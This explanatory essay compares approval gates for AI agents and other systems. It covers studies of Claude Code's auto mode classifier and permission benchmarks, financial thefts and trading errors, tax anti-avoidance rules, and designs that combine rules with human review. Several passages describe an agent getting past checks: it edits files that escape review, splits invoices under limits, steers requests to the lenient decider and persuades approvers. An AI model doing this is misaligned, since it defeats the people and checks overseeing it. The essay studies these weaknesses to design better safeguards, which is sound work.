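Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it commissioned the study and sells the product that did better. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But he noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop an ordinary-looking command that runs a malicious program.

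### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, and the users had agreed to such analysis. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

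These are shares of flagged sessions only, which makes the two modes hard to compare. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions but 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 of every million manual sessions would be flagged and involve serious harm, compared with 72 of every million auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look worse instead of better. Anthropic's article doesn't give the real flagging rates.

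Users could also choose their mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run under a user's automatic approval rule, without anyone seeing a prompt. Still, the comparison covers real work with something at stake, which the experiment lacked, and its result is in the same direction.

### Instructions that leave the target unclear

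Vague consent caused most of the classifier's known misses at launch. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April 2026, they gave Claude Code 128 instructions for routine maintenance, such as cancelling the user's "stale job for ticket 4812". The simulated systems also contained similar items that the user hadn't authorised the agent to touch. A fixed policy determined which items were authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

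| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits without review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their figure measures how the gate performs on its hardest cases, not how often it fails in normal use.

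More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual tool for deleting stored data, it edited the file that listed the data. Ji and colleagues don't consider this deliberate evasion, because the agent used the most natural tool it had. The unchecked edits explain only part of the result, since the classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review.

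The classifier did especially badly when an instruction named a single target, missing 94% of the unsafe actions, compared with 78% when the instruction covered a wide range and dropped the word "my". Some of this difference comes from the mix of tasks. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier was reacting to the scale of a command instead of checking whether the user had authorised its target. That check would often require looking up who owns a job, and in this design the classifier doesn't see the results of such lookups.

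The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks switched off. The difference of about four tasks could be due to chance. The test used only one model and ran each instruction once.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and now lists rules aimed at this kind of mistake. One blocks the agent from deleting a resource it didn't create unless the user named that resource. The miss rate on commands may therefore be much lower today, but the gap for file edits remains. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits in the working folder are still exempt, except those to protected files such as the agent's own settings. Restoring a file from version control doesn't undo the effects the edit has already had on a live system.

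### Commands that hide their effects

Sometimes a command's text gives no sign of danger. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that comes with the project. In October 2026, they published a test with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

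In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with their own gate, Caper, and kept the rest of Claude Code the same, the figure fell to 6.9%. Caper runs each command in an isolated environment without internet access and gives an AI reviewer a short report of what the command did. If the reviewer refuses, the software restores the earlier state. Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins in this set-up, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

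The gap was smaller on 682 more varied tasks, where 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper in its place. Without any approval, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of these tasks, but it ran in different software, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much harm auto mode prevents. Neither the agent nor the classifier used an Anthropic model in these tests, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product customers use.

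Wu and colleagues also varied what the reviewer could see in the tasks with hidden harm. When it saw the full conversation but no report of the effects, it let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it saw only the command and the report, it let 1.0% end in harm and blocked none of the harmless twins. The facts the gate had gathered for the report were therefore far more useful than the conversation.

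This test suited Caper well because the hidden harm was always damage to a file, which such a report shows clearly. But a program might detect that it is running in isolation and postpone the harm. The method also works only if the isolation holds, because restoring the earlier state can't recall a message or payment that has already left the isolated environment.

### Refusing what the user has permitted

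A reviewer can also fail by ignoring a valid permission. In October 2026, Jing, Chen and colleagues tested eight AI reviewers on this in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Auto mode was not among them. Each operation, such as a refund, appeared in four situations. The written evidence permitted it in two of them but not in the other two, for example because someone had withdrawn the permission. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half of the cases right.

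Two of the reviewers got all 160 cases right, while another allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Its makers had designed it to detect harmful content, and a forbidden operation such as an unauthorized refund doesn't contain any.

Jing and colleagues then gave three of the models 1,215 requests under formal access policies, some of them written in Cedar, the policy language described earlier. The best model wrongly approved one forbidden request and refused ten permitted ones. Requiring a second model's approval removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests, which would be worthwhile only if one wrong approval did more harm than 171 wrongful refusals. Ordinary policy software makes no mistakes on these requests because its answers were the answer key, so a company with a complete formal policy has little reason to ask a model.

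Some of the gate's apparent caution was due to malfunction. When the researchers asked a small model for a detailed review in a set format, the gate blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 of those cases the model hadn't produced a usable answer and the software blocked the operation by default. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went through. When software forced the model to keep to the format, the gate still blocked all the forbidden operations in that run and allowed 71 of the permitted ones. A company that counted only blocked forbidden operations would have rated the two versions equally.

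The best of these reviewers did much better than Claude Code's classifier did in April. The models and tasks were different, but the reviewers also had better information. Jing and colleagues gave every reviewer the policy and reliable evidence of who had authorised what, while the classifier had to infer permission from a vague instruction. This suggests that a company could improve an AI reviewer considerably by giving it trustworthy records of permission, even without a more capable model.

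### The present default and high-stakes changes

Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscriptions on 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), last checked against the software on 12 November, confirms that interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions that run without a user present, such as those started by a script, begin in manual mode. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the software refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program permits it. Sessions also start in manual mode at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

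For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on), Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Its testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but a tester who has just clicked through 50 prompts about a stranger's code is in a very different position from someone who gets a single prompt about their own live database. None of these studies measured how well people review such rare and important requests, so the advice rests more on plausibility than on evidence.

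A user can write a fixed rule that forces a prompt before a particular command, even in auto mode. The software applies this rule before the classifier, so the prompt appears even if the model misjudges the command. However, the rule matches the beginning of a command, and the agent can sometimes write the same command in a form the rule doesn't cover.

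## Case records from finance and tax law

Few of the approvals in the tests of coding agents involved much money. Many approvals in finance do, and serious failures are often investigated. Two failures can be compared directly because both happened on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a record of payments that many independent computers maintain together. In 2016 a program paid out money just as its code allowed, and in 2025 people signed away about $1.5 billion because their screens showed a false transaction.

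### A contract that paid out as written

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. Its members were to vote on projects, while a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, held the money and paid it out by fixed rules. In the spring of 2016 the fund raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

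Members who disagreed with the others could leave and take their share. On 17 June 2016, someone used an error in the contract's bookkeeping to collect the same share many times, withdrawing about 3.6 million ether. That ether was worth roughly $50 million at the time and made up nearly a third of the fund.

The fund's code released money automatically, so the attacker had no one to persuade. The organisers had declared in advance that the code was the whole agreement, which makes the case an unusually pure example of literal compliance. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate. The writer was never identified, but the argument was hard to rebut under the fund's own terms.

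The contract also contained a waiting period, which kept the ether in a linked account for several weeks. Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about whether to intervene. In an online poll weighted by holdings, about 87% of the votes favoured taking the money back, though the voters held only about 5% of all ether. On 20 July, most of the network switched to software that moved the ether into a new contract, from which The DAO's members could reclaim it. A minority kept the original record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

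People corrected the fixed rule, and most observers would probably say the correction was in the right direction. But it was possible only because enough people could be persuaded to reverse a theft in a record that its builders had meant to be permanent. A majority might also be persuaded to reverse an honest payment.

### Signers who saw a false transfer

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large part of its ether in a wallet with a cryptographic approval gate. At least three people had to sign each transaction before the wallet would carry it out, according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the data they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion.

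Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said afterwards that all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens. Later investigations traced the false display to Safe{Wallet}, the outside service through which Bybit managed its signatures, although on the day of the theft the security firm Trail of Bits thought that the attackers had compromised the signers' own devices. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers had altered Safe{Wallet}'s web page so that it misled only Bybit. A signer with a clean computer would have seen the same false transfer.

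This approval was manipulated, although no one argued with the signers. Requiring several signatures added little protection because all the signers relied on the same altered page.

The signers could also have checked the transaction on their hardware devices, since each key was on a separate device with its own small screen. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details there. That check might have prevented the theft. However, such devices often show a complicated transaction as long strings of characters that few people can interpret, so a more careful signer might not have understood what the screen showed.

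A fixed rule could have blocked the request whatever the signers believed. It would have let the wallet send ether only to a short list of Bybit's own addresses and refused every change to who controlled the wallet. The rule would have had to run somewhere the altered web page couldn't reach.

Bybit's loss was about 30 times The DAO's in dollars but far smaller in ether, at roughly 400,000 plus some related tokens, compared with 3.6 million. Because the price of ether had risen so much, the dollar figures are weak evidence of which kind of gate is more dangerous.

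Some people also called for Ethereum to reverse the Bybit theft, but it did not. The thieves faced no waiting period and moved the ether on almost immediately, so undoing their transactions would have meant undoing those of many uninvolved people.

### Valid signatures on unauthorised withdrawals

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The final approval seems to have been automatic. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges pay ordinary withdrawals from internet-connected wallets without a person approving each one, because customers want their money quickly. The wallet at the center of the theft had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions, too many to review by hand. Most of the stolen money left in about twenty minutes, and Binance's own systems signed every transaction.

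Binance first reported, in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, that an attacker had probably compromised an engineer's laptop and used it to submit unauthorised withdrawals from inside the company's systems. It found no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key. If this account is right, the cryptography worked, but the system that signed the withdrawals apparently trusted requests because they came from inside the company's systems, instead of checking that a customer had asked for the money.

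People may still have been deceived at an earlier stage. In early November, Binance said that the thieves had used sham job interviews and one of the exchange's internal AI tools (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*). These details help to explain how the intruders got in, but they don't identify the check that should have refused the withdrawals, such as a limit on the total amount, a list of permitted destinations or a second approval for unusually large sums.

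If Binance had no such limit, the theft supports adding fixed rules, but if it had one that the intruders could change, the theft shows the need to protect the records and settings a rule relies on. Binance promised a detailed technical report, and according to Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, it has hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its procedures.

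As with The DAO, people recovered part of the money by overriding the ordinary rules. Some cryptocurrencies have an issuer that can freeze them, and within a day Binance and its partners had frozen about $3 billion. The lack of a human override protected the thieves' remaining assets, which nobody can freeze and which Donnelly estimated at $3.33 billion.

### Sorting losses by cause

Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recounts that two weeks before the theft, someone asked the firm's Josselin Feist whether 2025 would bring a billion-dollar loss. He answered that if it did, "it won't be a smart contract, it'll be an operational security issue", meaning a failure in how people and organisations handle their keys, devices and approvals. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) lists two earlier such cases, at the exchange WazirX ($230 million)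 and the lending service Radiant Capital ($50 million).

The largest thefts since then fit his prediction. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, Binance $6.3 billion, and Bitget, another exchange, $387 million in September 2026. None of these thefts, which total about $8.2 billion, seems to have begun with a smart contract error like The DAO's.

Whether people or code appear to be the weak point depends on how one classifies the thefts. Security firms commonly classify them by how the intruder got in, which puts all $8.2 billion under compromised or deceived people. For a comparison of approval gates, it is more relevant who or what gave the final approval. By that measure, human approvers account for only Bybit's $1.5 billion. Automated signing approved the Binance withdrawals, and Donnelly writes that Bitget lost its money in the same way, so the other $6.7 billion or so, most of the total, would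 count against automated gates.

Three thefts also don't account for all of two years' losses. A sound breakdown would include the many smaller cases, including those where a contract's code was at fault, and would record the entry route separately from the final approval. Even the Bybit theft is hard to classify, because it involved altered software, an intrusion at a supplier and deceived signers.

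Loss figures also omit failed attempts, a larger problem that better classification wouldn't solve. Suppose one gate faces 1,000 attempts to steal $100 million each and stops 999 of them, while another faces a single attempt to steal $10 million and lets it through. The recorded losses are $100 million at the first gate and $10 million at the second, although the first is far more reliable. Comparing the two requires knowing how often thieves tried each gate, but thieves don't report their failures, and companies may not notice them or may prefer not to publish them.

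The 18.9 million transactions from Binance's wallet don't fill this gap. Nearly all are ordinary payments, so dividing one disaster by that number gives a tiny failure rate that is almost useless for judging how well the gate resists an intruder. A public blockchain also records only completed payments, so it doesn't show legitimate withdrawals that an exchange wrongly refused.

### A $444 billion entry error

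Regulators reconstructed much of what is usually missing for one morning in 2022, including what each gate stopped. On 2 May, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value. One unit of the index cost more than $7,000, so the software prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

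Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) each investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader checked the order before sending it. One field on the screen was supposed to show the total value, but a data feed had failed and the software used a price of −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. This looked like the expected sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one. The Bybit signers also relied on a screen that showed what they expected, though nobody had tampered with the one at Citigroup.

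The trading software then produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the other 646 were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them all with one click without reading to the end of the list.

A second window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and prompted the trader for final confirmation. The trader clicked "OK". The order then went to an automatic trading system with its own controls.

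| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected orders on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended orders during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. By then the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

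Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the mistaken order by value. The selling program also slowed the sales, because it was designed to spread them over the whole day. Otherwise, far more of the $189 billion that reached it could have been sold before anyone reacted.

The human checks did much worse. The team that normally watched such trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another monitoring group's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That group emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

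### The limit that London lacked

The hard blocks let $196 billion through because they applied to each company's shares separately. The limit was $2 billion per company, so a basket of 349 companies could in principle reach $698 billion without triggering a block. The $500 invoice limit has the same weakness on a much smaller scale, but here the weakness mattered even though the trader was not trying to avoid anything.

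Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had only a soft limit, of $100 million. The FCA concluded that a hard limit like New York's, which stood at $4 billion, would have cancelled the entire order. The soft limit triggered despite the failed data feed, although it couldn't display the total. This supports the FCA's conclusion because it suggests that the failed feed wouldn't have disabled a hard limit either.

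Eleven days after the error, Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London. It had already lowered the limit per company from $2 billion to $250 million, but a basket of 349 companies could still have reached about $87 billion, so the limit on the total was the more important repair. The $4 billion limit is still crude because it is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, and a mistaken order for $3 billion would pass. A lower limit could catch more errors, but it would also block more of the large orders that clients want.

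The trading system also suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff loosened this control by raising the threshold from 5% to 15%, and no one reviewed it until after the error two years later. The change may have been sensible at the time, but a fixed rule doesn't adapt when the reasons for it disappear, so someone has to review it.

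The case is good evidence that hard blocks work better than soft ones against typing errors, because the regulators could calculate what a stricter limit would have stopped. It is weaker evidence about the overall value of such limits, because one incident doesn't show how often traders rightly override a soft warning, or how many good orders a hard block would refuse over several years. Also, nobody tried to get around the limits. A dishonest trader who knew about the $4 billion limit could have submitted several baskets of $3.9 billion each.

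### A ban on splitting cash deposits

Legislators have long dealt with people who try to get around limits. Regulations under the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, to help the authorities find drug money and unpaid tax. Depositors could avoid a report by making several smaller deposits. Banks catch some of these by adding up a customer's cash transactions in a day, much as a payment gate could keep a running total, but a depositor can wait a day or use another bank.

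In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime to split transactions to evade the reports, a practice lawyers call structuring. A fixed dollar amount still triggers the report, but the ban depends on a person's purpose, so it also covers methods of splitting that Congress had not anticipated. If two people each deposit $9,500 on the same days and only one is trying to avoid a report, only that person commits an offence.

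In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered whether someone could be convicted of structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid a report, without knowing it was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000. When he learned that a large cash payment would be reported, he went to several banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. There was little doubt that he meant to avoid the report, but the Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the need to prove such knowledge, though prosecutors still had to prove that a person knew about the reports and meant to avoid them.

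The ban then caught people it was hardly meant for. Carole Hinders, who ran a small cash-only restaurant in Iowa, deposited her takings for years in amounts below $10,000 because she believed this saved the bank paperwork. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, seized nearly $33,000 from her account without charging her with any crime. The government dropped the case the following year. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring seizures and found that the money had come from legal sources in about nine out of ten.

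These cases show a specification gap in the test of purpose itself. Congress wanted the reports to help find crime, but the ban applied to anyone who meant to avoid a report, even if there was no crime to find. In 2019 Congress brought the rule closer to its aim by limiting such IRS seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that someone had split up to hide another crime.

The inspector general's figure covers only the cases that investigators chose to pursue, and owners of ordinary businesses may have been easier targets than drug traffickers. It therefore doesn't show that nine out of ten people who split deposits are innocent of everything else. The ban's main benefit is also the hardest to measure, because no record of the law's effects includes the criminals who decided not to split a deposit and instead kept the cash at home or never earned it.

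A test of purpose also makes persuasion possible again, because a court has to listen to an explanation that may be a lie. Courts can handle this better than an approver facing a prompt, because they have months, can demand bank records, and hear from both sides. But they decide after the deposit has been made, so a company that copied this approach would need a way to trace and recover bad payments.

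### The "double reasonableness" test in British tax law

British tax law has a broader provision of this kind, aimed at arrangements that fit the wording of a tax rule but abuse it. Judges already interpret tax laws in light of their purpose, but only within limits. In *HMRC v Mayes* (2011), the Court of Appeal allowed a tax deduction from a contrived series of transactions in life insurance bonds, although the taxpayer had no matching loss. Later that year Graham Aaronson, a barrister whom the government had asked to study the problem, recommended a general rule against the most artificial schemes. Parliament passed one, the general anti-abuse rule, in 2013.

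Under the rule, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, must first show that obtaining a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. This is not enough on its own, since people often choose a pension or a savings account partly for the tax relief. HMRC must then show that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Signs that it cannot include contrived steps, results that conflict with the policy behind the law, and the use of a shortcoming in the law's wording.

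Lawyers call the second step the double reasonableness test, because judges must decide whether anyone could reasonably consider the arrangement reasonable, not just whether they do themselves. Suppose 40% of competent tax advisers consider a scheme reasonable and 60% don't. If judges were divided in the same way and ruled on their own opinions, the taxpayer would lose about 60% of the time and could not know the outcome in advance. Under the double test the taxpayer should win, because many sensible people would defend the scheme. The rule is meant for schemes that almost no sensible person would defend.

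HMRC normally has to consult an advisory panel before it can apply the rule. Three members who don't work for HMRC study the arrangement and give an opinion. A court must consider the opinion but need not follow it. The panel makes the test less dependent on HMRC's own idea of what is reasonable, and its published opinions give other taxpayers some guidance.

The panel's first opinion, in 2017, found that a scheme that rewarded employees through gold to avoid tax was unreasonable. Most of the later opinions have also supported HMRC. But HMRC chooses which arrangements to refer and has every reason to begin with the most blatant, so one shouldn't conclude too much from this record. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose under the rule can also face a penalty of 60% of the tax they tried to avoid.

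The rule's effect on avoidance as a whole is much less certain. It may work mainly by discouraging advisers from selling certain schemes, and schemes that are never sold don't appear in any records. Parliament also introduced other measures at about the same time, including a power in 2014 to demand disputed tax before a case is settled. If avoidance fell afterwards, one couldn't say how much of the decline the general rule caused.

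The main objection is that such a rule makes the law less predictable. People are supposed to be able to work out their tax from the published law, but a taxpayer who follows every specific provision may still lose under a general one. Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards applies because judges settle part of the law's content only after the taxpayer has acted. HMRC also has no formal procedure for confirming in advance that the rule won't apply to an arrangement.

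The double test removes much of this objection, but only by weakening the rule. Critics who wanted a broader law complained that it would leave most avoidance untouched. In the example above, a scheme that 60% of advisers consider unreasonable does survive. Outcomes remain unpredictable in a narrower group of cases, where a scheme has a few defenders and a court has to decide whether their view is reasonable.

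## Designs that combine fixed rules with human judgment

Tax authorities can question a transaction years later, but an approval gate usually has to decide before an action takes effect. A company can combine a fixed rule with a person's judgment at that point in at least five ways:

- Double approval: a request needs a yes from both the rule and a person.
- Minimum: the rule sets the most lenient treatment allowed, and a person may only be stricter.
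- Escalation: the rule decides clear cases and sends the rest to a person.
- Delay: the rule approves, but people have a fixed time in which to veto.
- Override: the rule refuses, but a person may approve the request anyway.

### Bad approvals and wrongful refusals

Suppose an AI agent submits 900 good requests and 100 bad ones. The rule approves 90% of the good requests and 20% of the bad ones. The person also approves 90% of the good ones, but the agent gets 40% of the bad ones approved. Under the minimum and delay designs, the person checks only a third of what the rule approves. Under escalation, the rule approves 760 good and 10 bad requests outright, refuses 40 good and 50 bad ones, and sends the rest to the person.

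The results below assume that the rule and the person err independently. The third column shows the bad approvals if the agent becomes persuasive enough to get 80% of bad requests past the person.

| Design | Bad approvals | With a more persuasive agent | Wrongful refusals | Requests a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 20 | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Person alone | 40 | 80 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Double approval | 8 | 16 | 171 | 830 |
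| Minimum or delay | 16 | 19 | 117 | 277 |
| Escalation | 26 | 42 | 50 | 140 |
| Override | 52 | 84 | 9 | 170 |

With double approval, a minimum or a delay, nothing goes through unless the rule permits it, so bad approvals can't exceed the rule's 20, however persuasive the agent is. But the person's wrongful refusals add to the rule's. An override nearly eliminates wrongful refusals but lets through more bad requests than the person would alone, because the agent can either satisfy the rule or persuade the person.

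Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, analysed this choice for two equally reliable reviewers. Let α be the share of good projects, *x*₁ the gain from a good one and *x*₂ the loss from a bad one. A reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with probability *p*₂. Requiring both approvals is better than accepting either one if

(1 − α) *x*₂ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) > α *x*₁ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁).

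Requiring both approvals changes the outcome only for projects on which the reviewers disagree. If those projects do more harm than good on average, the organisation should require both.

The same reasoning works when the rule and the person have different error rates. In the example, the person would refuse 81 good requests and 12 bad ones that the rule approves. Double approval therefore beats the rule alone only if a bad approval does more than 6.75 times (81/12) as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The person would also approve 81 good requests and 32 bad ones that the rule refuses, so an override is worthwhile only if a bad approval does less than about 2.5 times (81/32) as much harm. Between those figures, the rule does better alone than with either addition. With the more persuasive agent, this range widens to about 1.3 to 20.

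### How much a second check adds

If two checks fail independently, their miss rates multiply. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier missed 11.0% and the testers missed 86.4%. Together, independent checks would have missed

0.110 × 0.864 = 0.095,

or 9.5%, and so caught 90.5%. In fact, adding the testers raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Independence predicts that they would catch about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught 6. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large shortfall. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both.

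Some software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, so that a majority vote would correct any one team's mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. According to a University of Washington lecture, they found that separately written versions often contain similar errors, so extra versions may add some reliability but don't multiply it.

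The main problem in Anthropic's experiment, though, was how little the testers caught, not shared errors. Even with full independence, they would have added only 1.5 percentage points. A reviewer who caught 60% of the commands that the classifier missed would have raised the total to about 95.6%.

A careful reviewer might well do better than these testers, who had no code of their own at risk. Claude Code's users do reject many of its plans. But reviewers who make an effort can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing coding agents, participants ran tests and inspected the results but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed more defects as they were on the others. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without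 Constant Oversight*, similarly found that people who read through an agent's steps missed small but important errors.

These studies don't settle how well a professional would guard a system they were responsible for. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning.

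Many hospitals have long required double approval for certain drugs, with two nurses checking each one. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A note on an approver's screen that a request has "passed the policy check" could likewise make the approver's review less independent. The company could instead have the approver decide before seeing the rule's result, but the approver would then have to read all 1,000 requests instead of 830.

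### Rare dangers

A rule that blocks most bad requests can make the person who reviews the rest less reliable, because people tend to miss what they seldom see. In the example, 10% of all requests are bad, but only 2.4% of those that pass the rule are (20 of 830). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If approvers behave similarly, double approval will let through more than the 8 bad requests in the table.

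Escalation, by contrast, gives the person more reason to stay alert, because 40 of the 140 requests that reach them, or 29%, are bad. The table's figures are based on the person being equally accurate under every design, so they don't reflect this advantage.

Adding another person may not help. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short periods with frequent targets and feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. A company could adapt this for its approvers by slipping in requests known to be bad and telling them afterwards which ones they approved. The company would also learn how often they approve bad requests.

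### A minimum that nobody can lower

If a gate can only approve or refuse, setting a minimum is the same as double approval, except that the person need not look at every request. The design is more useful when there are several levels of strictness. For example, a company's rule might require two quotes for a large purchase, and a manager could ask for a third but couldn't accept only one.

Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested this design with an AI model in the person's place. The model decided how to treat 166 invented but realistic new employees of a call-center company, choosing between standard handling, enhanced handling and mandatory human approval. Company policy required human approval for 43 of them, who combined access to sensitive data with a management role or a contractor's status. The software then applied

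final level = the stricter of (model's choice, policy minimum).

Without the minimum, a small model called Qwen2.5 gave all 43 enhanced handling, which was one level too low, and sent none to a person. With the minimum, all 43 went to a person. Another model, Llama 3.1, sent all 43 to a person even without the minimum, along with 10 employees who didn't need approval. With the minimum, it still sent 8 such employees, because a minimum can't correct excessive caution.

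The improvement from 0 to 43 follows from the formula, as Pacella and colleagues say. The models had also not received the policy, so their mistakes don't show how often a properly instructed model would choose too low a level. The fixed policy alone classified all 166 employees correctly, which left the models nothing to improve. The study shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that adding judgment above the minimum is worthwhile. It also did not test what a person would decide once involved.

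When several rules apply to one case, this system uses the strictest. This resolves conflicts predictably, but wrongful refusals add up across rules. If each of ten rules independently wrongly refuses 2% of good requests, together they refuse 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Some designs let a reviewer relax a rule's finding in limited cases. In *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for AI agents, fixed checks rate an action's risk and an AI model reviews the doubtful cases. The model may raise the rating, but can lower it only with a separately verified clearance for that action. It can't lower the rating for the most serious findings, even with clearance.

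### Unclear cases and who chooses them

Companies recommend escalation more often than any other design. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told US officials that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person, while Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking a person to approve every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the usual order, in which the gate applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sends the remaining actions to a person.

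AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed logic to decide which cases are clear. The logic combines the type of action and its target with signals such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. Reading data needs no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If no reviewer answers in time, the gate should normally block the action. Because no language model makes the final decision, an agent can't use persuasion to get an action placed in a lower category.

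But the agent still chooses the details of its request, and those details determine the request's category. It can steer a bad request to whichever decider is more likely to approve it. An agent that expects the person to refuse a $2,000 purchase can split it into four invoices that the rule approves. An agent that expects the rule to refuse can change the request so that it counts as unclear, then argue its case to the person. In the example, if the agent moves the 50 bad requests that the rule would have refused into the unclear group, bad approvals rise from 26 to 46, or to 82 with the more persuasive agent. Steering doesn't help the agent under double approval, because both deciders must approve the request.

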